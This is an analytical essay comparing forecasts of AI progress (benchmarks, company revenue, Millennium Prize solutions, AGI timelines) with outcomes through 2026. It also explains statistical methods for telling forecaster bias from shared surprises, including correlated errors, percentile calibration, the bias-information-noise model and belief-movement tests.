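| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call computers or technological change the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were good. Two were almost exactly right, two were too low and one was too high. Respondents could also give a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result, and across the five benchmarks about 81% of those ranges contained it.

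The near-perfect FrontierMath forecast was partly luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 24%, up from a record of 2%. The median forecast was too low among people who answered before the announcement and too high among those who answered after it, and pooling the two groups produced 40%. A difference in testing may also have misled late respondents, since the 24% came from OpenAI and the final result from Epoch AI, whose own tests gave o3 at most 18.7%.

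On Cybench, some respondents predicted that AI companies would avoid reporting high scores, since a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny. Others noted that the test was hard, without extrapolating from earlier results. The forecast for SWE-Bench Verified was too high partly because people expected companies to train their models for it and expected scores to keep climbing steeply to about 90%.

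Revenue was the largest miss, with only 58% of the 80% ranges containing the result. The question's outdated starting value explains some, but not most, of the error. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple. Tripling the correct starting value of $6.4 billion gives $19.2 billion, which is still too low because actual revenue grew 4.8-fold.

The same people forecast that public concern about AI would rise by about 1.6 percentage points, but it rose by only about 0.2. Some who gave high forecasts thought job losses or safety fears would make AI a major public issue within the year. Others may have just picked a small round number such as 1% or 2%, which looks modest but is several times the starting value.

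Survey respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise the risk ratings it gives its own models. The median forecast was 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time, and nearly two-thirds of it comes from the weapons question. Forecasters had argued that models couldn't invent truly new threats, but under OpenAI's criteria a model could also qualify for the higher rating by giving beginners meaningful help. A fourth question, on persuasion, couldn't be scored because OpenAI dropped that category from its framework.

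### The 2022 tournament of experts and superforecasters

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 experts and superforecasters in 2022. By the time of the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*, 38 of its 172 questions had known answers. On four AI questions, the participants had given these probabilities to what actually happened:

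| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of 57 subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

Both groups expected too little, and superforecasters were further off on every question. The four misses aren't independent, though.

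The participants expected much faster progress on green technology than occurred, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general. The experts' median forecast was that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the superforecasters' was 0.32 million. The real figure was 0.01 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram, compared with forecasts of $3.50 and $4.50.

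Although the experts had an advantage on AI, they and the superforecasters were about equally accurate overall on the resolved questions in the experts' fields. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but even the median didn't beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. Accuracy on these questions didn't correlate with participants' views on long-term risks, so we can't use the scores to decide whose estimate of extinction risk to believe.

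### LEAP's forecasts and the results of 2026

LEAP's first surveys are more recent, and AI has already passed several of their long-range forecasts. In summer 2025, the panel forecast the highest score on the first three tiers of FrontierMath, after seeing that the record was then 19%. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert expected 75% by the end of 2030, and the median member of the public 50%. Only 23% of the experts gave a median forecast of 90% or more. According to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), the record had reached 94% by September 2026, more than four years before the deadline.

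The question asks for the highest score achieved by the deadline, so a lower score from a later model can't change this result. The organizers can still adjust it if they find that a model was trained on the test's problems. If Epoch AI changes the problems, the organizers plan to have models tested on the April 2025 version.

Models beat the forecast on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) even sooner. Todd puts the top score at 53% by the end of 2025, well above what the median expert had expected for 2030. But this result is easy to over-interpret because, as a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's report pointed out, the set had only 15 problems. At the time of the survey, the best models had each solved one, and together they had solved three. GPT-5.2's 33% meant five problems, only two more than the earlier models had solved between them. Each problem is worth almost seven points, so the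 experts' forecast of 14% for 2026 amounted to one more problem in a year.

The forecasts missed by less on METR's measure of task length. The May result of about three hours had already passed the public's median forecast for the end of 2026 and was close to the medians for experts (3.4 hours) and superforecasters (3.5 hours). Todd, who is on the panel, forecast 6 hours and in October considered this on track. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the groups also disagree about when AI will reach eight-hour tasks, with median forecasts of 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. Superforecasters usually expect slower progress than experts, but on this question they expect faster progress.

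Revenue forecasts were too low again. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. Forecasters also underestimated the use of AI at work. Most expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%.

### Forecasts of a Millennium Prize solution

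The Millennium Prize Problems are seven famous mathematical problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. By 2025, mathematicians had solved one. In September 2026, AI solved a second, the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, produced with AI, followed in November. Forecasts from the two preceding years were generally much more cautious:

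| Forecast | When | What has to happen | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, in the AI Impacts survey | December 2024 | AI solves an open problem such as a Millennium Prize one | Median around 2054 |
| Manifold, five-year ranges | July 2025 | AI solves one in 2025–2029 | 31% |
| Manifold, wider ranges | July 2025 | AI solves one in 2025–2029 | 55% |
| LEAP experts | August–September 2025 | AI solves one or substantially helps | 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 |
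| Metaculus, 230 forecasters | November 2025 | AI solves the next one | 38% |
| Metaculus, 21 forecasters | November 2025 | Anyone proves or disproves the Riemann hypothesis | Median December 2059 |
| Metaculus, 17 forecasters | June 2026 | AI solves one independently and a peer-reviewed journal publishes the result | Median December 2035 |

The researchers' date was about 28 years too late, and the Riemann date about 33 years. Official recognition may take years, but that can't close these gaps. The 38% forecast in *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020) is a milder miss, since events with a 38% chance happen often.

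The crowd moved in the wrong direction on the last question in the table, Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024). In January 2025, the median forecast was December 2033, with a 39% chance of a date before 2030. By June 2026, the median had moved two years later and the chance had fallen to 26.5%. AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem three months after that. Only 14 people had forecast at the earlier date and 17 at the later one, so a few of them could have caused the whole shift. A journal could still publish an AI proof before 2030, so a date before then remains possible.

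The two Manifold forecasts differ by 24 points although both cover the same five years. *In what year will artificial intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?* split the years from 2030 to 2050 into four answers, and traders gave them a combined 70%. *In what year will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?*, whose title differs only in capitalization, offered a single answer for 2030–2049, and traders gave it 35%. Traders may have spread their probability over the answers they saw. Each market had only about 50 traders, so a lack of trading could also explain why the contradiction lasted.

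LEAP's forecasts are harder to judge because of the prize rules. The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* includes superforecaster Dan Mayland's explanation that a problem counts as solved only once the Clay institute recognizes the solution, at least two years after publication. Mayland gave a 2% chance for 2027 because that would have required a solution before the end of 2025. The Navier–Stokes proof came too late, so the 2027 question should resolve No, and 2% will score better than the expert median of 10%. Even someone certain that AI would solve the problem in September 2026 should also have forecast a chance near zero.

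The 2030 forecast is still open. The Clay institute could recognize a 2026 proof in 2028, but it took more than seven years to recognize the one earlier solution. Experts and superforecasters both had medians of about 20%, and Mayland gave 40%. We can't tell how much of the caution came from the rules and how much from doubts about AI. Panelists gave both reasons in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025). Many of those with low forecasts cited the two-year wait, but others thought current AI lacked the creativity to develop new concepts. One panelist quoted the Clay institute's president, who had said in June 2025 that AI was very far from saying anything serious about these problems.

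Panelists with high forecasts often cited a January 2025 statement by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. He said that the company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, perhaps within a year and a half. Later press reports identified the problem as Navier–Stokes. OpenAI, rather than Google DeepMind, solved it about 20 months after his statement.

### Errors by type of question

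The direction of error varies more by type of question than by who made the forecast:

| Type of question | Platforms | Open survey for 2025 | Experts and superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | Too low in the AI progress tournament; fairly well calibrated in Steinhardt's contests | Two about right, two too low, one too high | Too low, often by a lot |
| Scientific and mathematical feats | Too late on informatics gold and the Riemann hypothesis | Not asked | Too low on olympiad gold; Millennium forecasts still open |
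| AI company revenue | No comparable scores | Too low by almost half | Too low |
| Wider social effects | No comparable scores | Public concern too high | AI use at work slightly too low; no large change in jobs or GDP, as most expected |
| Computing power and number of papers | Too high | Not asked | No comparable scores |

The cells are based on very different amounts of evidence. The tournament results for benchmarks and computing power use dozens of questions in total, while the survey has one question about revenue and one about public concern. OpenAI's risk ratings don't fit any of the rows because they depend both on what models can do and on how the company judges its own products.

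Social effects are also a mixed category, covering whether people use AI at work, worry about it or lose their jobs to it. A forecaster can be too high on one of these and too low on another. The survey's respondents underestimated revenue and overestimated concern, so they evidently weren't biased in the same direction on every question about AI.

### Did almost everyone expect too little?

In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who published his own forecasts in 2025, compared the forecasts of several groups with about 18 months of progress. He argues that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and only the leaders of AI companies tended to be too optimistic. As a rule of thumb, he suggests that what the leaders said would happen in six months usually took six to 18 months.

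His own record fits the argument. He had been accused of believing company hype, yet he gave only a 7% chance that AI would solve a Millennium-type problem by the end of 2027. He names two mistakes. In early 2025, it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he forecast progress halfway between the old and new trends, but the new trend held. He also treated a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark as a small step. If scores grow by a constant factor, that step is as large as a rise from 10% to 20%.

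In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a forecasting researcher who came third in the AI Digest survey, expected AI to complete 24-hour software tasks half the time by the end of the year, with a range of 15 to 40 hours. The best model at the time managed about five hours. Within weeks a new model reached about 12 hours, and in Planned Obsolescence (2026), Cotra raised her guess to more than 100. The 12-hour estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the benchmark had few tasks long enough to test the newest models.

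In August, she also scored ten other predictions for 2026. She had given five tasks about an 80% chance and five harder ones about 20%, which implied that about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones would be done by December. By mid-August, AI had clearly done two of the easier tasks, including the hardest problem at that year's mathematical olympiad, and probably a third. It had arguably done one of the harder tasks, a publishable result in mathematics. These counts are compatible with good calibration. Still, Planned Obsolescence estimates that milestones arrived 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. The difference was largest in mathematics. AI was nowhere near organizing a 100-guest wedding by itself, and it was unclear whether it could manage a child's birthday party. Cotra notes that she chose tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and that such tasks are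 also easier for AI.

Some forecasters expected progress sooner than it came. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, Elon Musk thought it increasingly likely in December 2024 that AI would surpass the intelligence of any single human by the end of 2025. At the end of 2025, AI still failed most FrontierMath problems.

The most detailed example is AI 2027, a scenario published in 2025 in which AI reaches superintelligence within about three years. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, by Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), two of the scenario's authors, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, so a year of predicted progress took about 18 months. By July 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo had raised their estimate to about 75%, or 16 months. Todd, who cites a range of 70% to 90%, counts the scenario among the most accurate forecasts. He adds that it described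 the path its authors thought most likely, which was faster than their median. Even this scenario underestimated revenue growth, predicting that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

Todd's comparison also has a timing problem. A forecast for 2030 can prove too low as soon as AI passes it, but it can't prove too high until 2030. For instance, LEAP's experts expected self-driving cars to provide 7.3% of US ride-hailing trips in 2027 and 20% in 2030, while Mayland expected 2.2% and 17.3%. If the experts are too optimistic, nobody can show it yet. A list of errors compiled in October 2026 will therefore contain too many underestimates, just as the first date questions to resolve on Metaculus were mostly those where the event came early.

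A fair test counts only forecasts whose deadline has passed. Those forecasts still support Todd on mathematics and revenue. They support him less on benchmarks in general, where AI Digest's respondents were close on average, and not at all on public concern. The test excludes the platforms' forecasts for 2026, which nobody can score in full until the year ends.

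## How to tell bias from information

Experts and superforecasters underestimated AI benchmark results several times in a row. They may lean toward caution, in which case their next forecasts will probably be too low as well. Or AI progress may have sped up once, in a way nobody could have foreseen, and raised the results of every question that was open then.

### One surprise, many misses

The miss on a benchmark question, meaning the result minus the forecast, has three parts:

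miss = b + s + e

Here b is the forecasters' bias, which stays the same from year to year. The surprise s changes each year and affects all of that year's questions, while e affects only one question. Averaging over many questions removes e, but a single year's average still contains b + s, and no calculation can separate the two.

The number of questions therefore overstates the evidence. The formula for correlated forecasters also works for questions. If the misses on any two questions have a correlation of r, then n questions are worth this many independent ones:

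n / [1 + (n − 1)r]

With r = 0.3, 50 benchmark questions are equivalent to about three independent ones (50 / 15.7). An unlimited number of questions would be equivalent to only 3.3.

Suppose 35 of the 50 results are above the crowd's median. If the crowd were unbiased, we would expect about 25. If the questions were independent, 35 would be 2.8 standard deviations above that, which is strong evidence of bias. With a correlation of r = 0.3 between questions, it is only 0.7 standard deviations above, which would often happen by chance.

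More years of forecasts help much more than more questions per year. If the typical miss is 20 points and misses in the same year have a correlation of r = 0.3, the surprise shared by a year's questions has a standard deviation of about 11 points. An analyst would then need about five years of 50 questions each to distinguish a constant 10-point bias from zero, assuming the surprises are unrelated from year to year.

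Nobody knows the right value of r for AI questions, but a rough adjustment is better than none. In a 2024 post about its tournament for forecasting bots, Metaculus proposed giving related questions less weight. A hundred identical questions should count as one, and each question in a group of N logically related ones gets a weight of log₂(N + 1) / (N + 1). Three related questions then count as 1.5 in total, and 50 count as between five and six. One bot rose from 13th to 6th place under these weights, largely because three of its worst scores were on questions about geomagnetic storms.

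Another method is to treat each underlying story as one observation. Fan, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *Whether Is Not When*, sorted hundreds of series of Polymarket contracts into 45 "storylines", such as the confrontation between the United States and Iran. To calculate margins of error, they resampled whole storylines instead of single contracts. An analyst of AI forecasts could do the same by grouping all the questions that one major model release affected.

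### Where results fall in the forecast

Open Philanthropy tested the AI progress tournament for bias by checking whether the results were spread evenly across the percentiles of the forecast curves. The same test works for any set of questions about dates or quantities. If the forecasts are unbiased and calibrated, about a tenth of the results should fall between the 0th and 10th percentiles, another tenth between the 10th and 20th, and so on.

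An uneven spread of results across the forecasts' percentiles indicates the kind of error. Too many results at high percentiles mean that the forecasts were too low. Too many at both ends mean that the forecast curves were too narrow, which shows overconfidence but no consistent tendency to forecast too high or too low. This was the pattern for the numeric questions in the 2021 review of Metaculus.

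The average percentile measures whether forecasts lean high or low. If the forecasts are calibrated, it should be about 50, and a single percentile has a standard deviation of about 29. Suppose the 50 benchmark results have an average percentile of 65. If the results were independent, the average would have a standard deviation of 4.1 points, and 65 would be almost four standard deviations too high. If each pair of results has a correlation of 0.3, the standard deviation is 16 points, so 65 is less than one standard deviation from 50.

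Correlation can make forecasts look biased, but pooling can also hide a real bias, as it did in that tournament, where errors on benchmarks and computing power canceled out. An analyst should therefore check each category separately, and should choose the categories before looking at the results, because someone who tries enough categories afterward will find one that looks biased by chance.

Date questions need extra care because the first ones to resolve are skewed toward milestones that arrived early. Results beyond the end of an open-ended range are also hard to interpret, because the analyst knows only that they fall somewhere in the last part of the forecast curve.

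An even spread also doesn't show that forecasters know anything, since in a stable period someone who always forecasts the historical range of yearly gains would produce an even spread too.

### Measuring bias, information and noise together

*Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) presents a statistical model that estimates the bias, information and noise in forecasts at the same time. The model applies to yes/no questions and needs the individual forecasts, not just the crowd's median.

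The model imagines adding up every signal for and against an event, including signals that nobody has seen yet. Call the total Z. The event happens if Z is above zero. Each forecaster sees some of these signals, misses others and picks up some that are irrelevant. Call the forecaster's own total X. Then:

- bias = average of X − average of Z
- information = covariance of X and Z
- noise = variance of X − covariance of X and Z

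The scale is set so that Z has variance 1 and an all-knowing forecaster has an information score of 1. The forecaster reports the probability Φ(X / √(1 − information)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This formula assumes forecasters don't know their own bias and noise, since otherwise they would correct for them.

Satopää and colleagues use two coin tosses to explain the difference between information and noise. Someone forecasting whether both coins will land heads should say 25% if they know nothing about either toss. If they see the first toss, they will say 50% after heads and 0% after tails. The variation in these forecasts is information because it is related to the outcome. If they mistake the toss of an unrelated coin for the first toss, their forecasts vary just as much, but the variation is all noise.

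They applied the model to a geopolitical forecasting tournament that US intelligence sponsored from 2011 to 2015. They turned every question around so that Yes meant a change from the status quo. The table compares two groups on the same 140 questions, 30 days before the outcome:

| | Untrained individuals | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | 0.36 | −0.09 |
| Information | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| Noise | 1.02 | 0.28 |
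| Brier score | 0.19 | 0.08 |

About 20% of the events happened, so a bias of 0.36 would raise the forecast of someone with no information and no noise from 20% to 32%. The superforecasters' bias was too small to distinguish from zero, but lower noise explained more of their advantage than lower bias did. A tutorial that warned forecasters about common biases also worked almost entirely by reducing noise.

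To use the model on AI forecasts, an analyst would word every question so that Yes means faster progress. Suppose 40% of the milestones arrive on time and a panel has a bias of −0.5. If the panel had no information and no noise, its members would forecast 23% for every milestone. A second panel might have the same average forecast but much more information, so its members would give higher probabilities to the milestones that arrive on time. Both panels need the same upward correction, but only the second panel's forecasts help identify which milestones are likely to arrive on time.

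The model assumes that questions are independent, apart from what the three parameters explain. Satopää and colleagues checked this in their own data and found an average correlation of only 0.12 between forecasts of different events. AI questions are probably more correlated, in which case a surprise that affected many of them at once would show up in the model as bias. The comparisons also used 87 to 191 questions each, while the 2022 tournament of experts and superforecasters had produced only four comparable results on AI. The model's "bias" also measures only whether forecasts are too high or too low overall. The favorite-longshot bias raises low forecasts and lowers high ones, so these effects could cancel out and leave the model's bias at zero.

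*Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (2021), by the same team, used this method to compare ways of combining forecasts. It found that simple averaging works almost entirely by reducing noise, while prediction markets also reduced bias and added information.

*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) applied the model to language models trained with different scoring rules. Training with the Brier score improved information the most, while training with the log score did more to reduce noise. The three estimated parts didn't quite add up to the actual improvement because they come from a simplified model of how people and machines forecast.

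### Forecasts that move too much

A forecast can also look wrong before anyone knows the outcome. If a probability swings for a year and ends where it started, the forecasters have changed their minds a lot without becoming more certain. Augenblick and Rabin (2021) turned this idea into a test in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*.

The movement of a forecast is the sum of its squared changes. Its uncertainty is p(1 − p), where p is the forecast probability. Uncertainty is highest at 50% and zero once the answer is known. If forecasters update correctly, the average movement over many questions equals the average fall in uncertainty. For a question followed until it resolves, the expected movement therefore equals the uncertainty of the first forecast.

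Suppose a crowd forecasts whether AGI will arrive by the end of 2030, and its probabilities at six-month intervals are 30%, 45%, 35%, 55%, 40% and 60%. The squared changes are 0.0225, 0.01, 0.04, 0.0225 and 0.04, which add up to 0.135, a fair amount of movement. Uncertainty, measured as p(1 − p), rose slightly from 0.21 to 0.24.

One question is very weak evidence of bias. If the event happens, the last step from 60% to 100% adds 0.16 and brings the total movement to 0.295, compared with an expected 0.21. But a forecast that stays at 30% and then jumps to Yes has a movement of 0.49, and this should happen to three in ten correct 30% forecasts. By Augenblick and Rabin's formula, a single question that starts at 30% is suspicious at the usual 5% level only if its movement exceeds about 2.5, which would take about 110 swings of 15 points.

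Pooling questions makes the test much stronger. Augenblick and Rabin suggest using it only when the total movement is at least 3, which would take about 15 resolved questions that start at 30%. In data from the same geopolitical tournament, individuals' forecasts moved 20% more than the fall in their uncertainty justified. Prices for sports events on Betfair, a betting exchange, moved about the right amount after the researchers removed rapid changes that looked like trading noise. So individual forecasters may overreact even if a market as a whole doesn't.

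Trading noise matters even more in thin AI markets. If a price randomly differs from the market's real forecast by about 3 percentage points each day, the noise adds about 0.66 to a year's movement when prices are read daily, but only 0.02 when they are read monthly. The daily figure is three times the total movement expected for a question that starts at 30%.

The test can also miss a serious bias. A crowd whose initial probabilities are always too low, but who respond sensibly to news, will pass it while the questions are open. When the questions resolve, the final jumps to Yes will be larger and more frequent than they should be, so the test may detect the bias. But a surprise that makes 15 milestones arrive at once produces the same jumps.

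### Why a big shift after a model release isn't proof of bias

Forecasts are supposed to change when forecasters learn something. If a new model does much better than expected and the median AGI date moves two years earlier, that change alone doesn't show that the old forecast was biased.

Suppose a crowd gives a milestone a 30% chance of happening by a fixed date. It also thinks there is a 25% chance that the next model will be a breakthrough, which would raise the forecast to 54%. Otherwise the forecast would fall to 22%. The probability-weighted average of the two possible forecasts is 0.25 × 54% + 0.75 × 22% = 30%, which matches the current forecast. A 24-point jump after a breakthrough would therefore not mean that the crowd's earlier forecast was a mistake.

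An analyst who studies only the weeks after breakthroughs will see only upward jumps. Forecasts fall slightly after disappointing releases and in quiet months, so a fair test has to include those periods too. A predictable average change would be evidence of bias. If the forecast rose by an average of three points per release, counting the disappointing ones, forecasters should have raised it in advance.

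Median dates are harder to check for bias than probabilities because they can shift predictably even when forecasts are unbiased. If a milestone has a 10% chance of arriving each year, the median date is always about 6.6 years away. Each year that passes without it moves the median date one year later, even though forecasters have learned nothing about the yearly chance.

Augenblick and Rabin also show that there is no general limit on how much an expected date can move. The limit depends on how uncertain forecasters were, because the squared movements of the mean should add up, on average, to the variance of the original forecast. For example, the stronger Metaculus AGI question has an interquartile range of about 8.6 years, which implies a variance of about 40 if the curve is bell-shaped. Its median fell from February 2033 to November 2030, a drop of 2.25 years, or about 5 when squared.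 That is only about an eighth of the squared movement that the crowd's uncertainty would justify. This estimate is rough because the rule applies to means, not medians, and the curve is unlikely to be bell-shaped.

How the forecast moves after the shift is more informative. An analyst could record how much it changes in the week after each major release and then over the following two months. Forecasters overreact if the later change usually reverses part of the first, and underreact if it usually continues in the same direction. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found that people overreacted to weak evidence and underreacted to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. If AI forecasters do the same, they change their forecasts too much after rumors and too little after a real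 breakthrough.

Agreement between forecasts is weaker evidence than it looks. Sarma and colleagues note that predicted dates for AGI have moved earlier in surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power, under several definitions of AGI. They consider this a stronger signal than a shift in any one of them. The agreement does make it unlikely that a quirk of wording or a few odd forecasters caused the shift. But everyone was watching the same AI models improve, so the agreement can't show whether people read that evidence correctly or all overreacted to it.

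Another useful check is whether the shift brought the forecast closer to the result. When Spiro accounted for this, an apparent influence of chatbots on the crowd mostly disappeared. For AGI, nobody can check this until the question resolves.

### Contradictions between related questions

Some errors show up as soon as two forecasts are side by side. AI can't be more likely to pass a test by 2028 than by 2030. Nor can "AI solves a famous problem and a journal publishes the proof" be more likely than "AI solves a famous problem" by the same date. For two events A and B, the forecasts should also satisfy:

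P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B if A happens)

If a crowd gives AI a 60% chance of passing a programming test, and a 50% chance of passing a robotics test if it passes the programming test, the crowd should give AI a 30% chance of passing both.

In active markets, prices rarely imply the contradiction that an event is less likely by a later deadline than by an earlier one. Fan and colleagues studied 282 series of Polymarket contracts on geopolitical events, with the contracts in each series differing only in their deadlines. A contract with a later deadline was more than 2 cents cheaper than one with an earlier deadline in only 0.6% of daily readings.

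Such a series can also show what kind of information the prices contain. Suppose contracts on an AI milestone arriving by the end of 2027, 2028 and 2030 cost 12, 30 and 50 cents. Traders then give the milestone a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2030 and, if it arrives by then, a 24% chance (12/50) of arriving by the end of 2027. Fan and colleagues scored these two parts separately and found that only about an eighth of the information in geopolitical prices concerned timing. If AI markets are similar, they may be good at predicting whether a milestone will happen by the last deadline but poor at predicting when.

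Forecasts can appear to contradict each other without being biased. The undated forum post *Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?* compared the medians of the two Metaculus AGI questions, which were about 57 months apart. A third question, on the number of months between the two events, had a median of only 25.82 months.

But the difference between two medians needn't equal the median difference. Suppose a forecaster considers three scenarios equally likely:

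| Scenario | Weakly general AI | General AI | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2027 | 2028 | 1 year |
| B | 2028 | 2033 | 5 years |
| C | 2036 | 2037 | 1 year |
| **Median** | **2028** | **2033** | **1 year** |

A forecaster can give median dates five years apart and a median gap of one year without contradicting herself. Readers who replied to *Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?* offered other explanations. Different people may have answered each question, and some may not have known about the other questions. The post also says that the third question may not have defined weak AGI in the same way.

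Real contradictions can still give early warning of inaccurate forecasts. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) found that AI forecasters with more consistent conditional probabilities tended to have better Brier scores, so researchers could rank them before the questions resolve. Nobody has shown the same for human crowds on AI questions. A contradiction also doesn't identify which forecast is wrong, and a crowd can be consistent even if it puts every milestone five years too late.

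### Two titles for the same criteria

A split-ballot experiment can separate bias from information before the question resolves. Each forecaster sees one of two titles, chosen at random, above the same resolution criteria. If the two groups give very different forecasts, at least one group must be biased.

The stronger Metaculus AGI question would be a good candidate for testing whether a question's title affects forecasts. Half the forecasters would see its four tests under the title "When will the first general AI system be devised?" and half under "When will an AI system pass these four tests?". Metaculus would then compare the average probability each group gives to a date before 2030. No forecasting platform is known to have done this.

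Several details could spoil the experiment:

- The title may affect who opens the question, since people with strong views may be more likely to click on "general AI". Metaculus should invite people with a neutral label and show them the title only after they have agreed to forecast.
- Each group would have to forecast without seeing a median. If both saw the same one, copying would reduce the difference between them, and if each saw only its own group's, copying could make an early gap last.
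- Many regular users already know the question and its forecast, so the platform would have to recruit new forecasters or write a new question of the same kind.

The experiment would also need many forecasters. If individual probabilities have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, it would need about 400 per group to reliably detect a difference of 5 points, or about 100 per group for a difference of 10. The existing question has attracted about 1,900 forecasters, but over six years.

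Finding no difference wouldn't prove that people had read the criteria, because both groups might have skimmed them and relied on a general feeling about AI. A short quiz on the four tests after the forecast would help check whether they had read them.

### The same question on several platforms

When two platforms forecast the same question, a surprising outcome affects both errors equally, so subtracting one error from the other cancels it out. If one forecast is 40% and the other 55%, the difference is 15 points whatever happens. Comparing the platforms can therefore reveal a bias specific to one of them, but not a bias they share, which also cancels out.

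A small price gap between two prediction markets doesn't necessarily mean that their crowds disagree. Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price*, studied more than 100,000 events on ten prediction markets and found that about 6% had a matching or closely related market on another platform. Even in the busiest of these markets, prices typically stayed 2% to 4% away from the level where traders could no longer profit from the difference. They attribute this to practical obstacles, such as having to tie up money on both platforms until the event is over. A 3-point gap between two AI markets is therefore weak evidence of bias on either.

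Larger gaps between markets often come from differences in their rules. Kalshi and Polymarket both offered markets on New York's highest temperature, but Kalshi used a weather station in Central Park and Polymarket used one at LaGuardia Airport. *Two Models of Event Finality* (2026) points out that two contracts can settle the same way and still differ in cases that didn't come up, such as a postponement or a corrected result. Two markets on the same AI benchmark might seem identical until Epoch AI revises a score after the deadline.

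For AI, the comparison would be most useful between a real-money market and Metaculus, since only the market locks up forecasters' money. If the two had identical criteria and the market consistently gave unlikely milestones higher probabilities, the reward system would be a plausible cause, but so would the difference between the crowds. Gebele and Matthes left out Metaculus and Manifold because nobody risks real money there, so their results don't show how large such gaps usually are.

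### Recalibrating and reweighting the crowd

If old forecasts show a stable error, an analyst can correct new ones, but only with data from similar questions. Le estimates that Kalshi events priced at 75 cents happened about 89% of the time in politics and 69% in weather. A correction based on political markets would raise a 75-cent weather price that should be lowered.

Even within one subject, estimates of the recalibration slope are uncertain. Le found that estimation noise accounted for about half the variation in slopes between different kinds of trades. Anyone using an unusually high or low slope should therefore first move it about halfway back toward the average. If the average slope is 1.1 and a small set of AI markets gives 1.5, 1.3 would be a better guess.

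Giving more weight to forecasters with good records has a different weakness, which is that a good record may reflect luck. Suppose 20 of 100 forecasters always expect benchmark scores to be 10 points higher than the others do. After one year of surprisingly fast progress, all 20 will be at the top of the rankings. They may understand AI better, or they may be habitual optimists who had a good year. With a correlation of r = 0.3 between questions, fifty benchmark questions provide only about as much evidence as three independent ones. If the site gives these 20 people most of the weight and progress returns to normal, its forecasts will be too high.

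Track records are more useful when they cover several years and include periods of both fast and slow progress. Noisy forecasters are easier to identify from a track record than biased ones, because noise is visible in the scatter of a person's errors within a single year. On Metaculus, weighting forecasters by track record made little difference to accuracy across all subjects, and the results on AI questions were mixed.

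### How an old surprise can create a new bias

The most obvious correction for years of low forecasts is to raise the next ones, but forecasters may already have done this themselves. Suppose models start a year at 40% on a benchmark. The crowd expects the usual gain of 20 points, but a new training method produces 30. The next year, models start at 20% on a harder test. The crowd now knows about the method and expects another 30 points. An analyst sees last year's miss and adds 10 points to the new forecast:

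| | Crowd's forecast | Result | With 10 points added |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 60% | 70% | 70% |
| Second year | 50% | 50% | 60% |

The correction would have been perfect in the first year, but in the second it would have made an accurate forecast 10 points too high. If the analyst makes the same adjustment to 50 benchmark forecasts, all 50 will be too high for the same reason.

Something similar could have happened on Metaculus. The 2021 review found that lowering every yes/no forecast by 16 percentage points would have improved the scores on questions that had already resolved. On later questions, the same cut would have lowered the crowd's 18% chance of a language model solving 40% of FrontierMath to 2%, a small improvement, since none did by the deadline. But it would have lowered the 38% chance that AI would solve the next Millennium Prize Problem to 22%, and AI solved it ten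 months later. If that question resolves Yes, the cut would have worsened the average Brier score for the two questions from 0.21 to 0.30.

A partial correction is safer. If B is the typical size of a lasting bias and V is the variance of the average miss due to surprises and chance, the best correction is:

average miss × B² / (B² + V)

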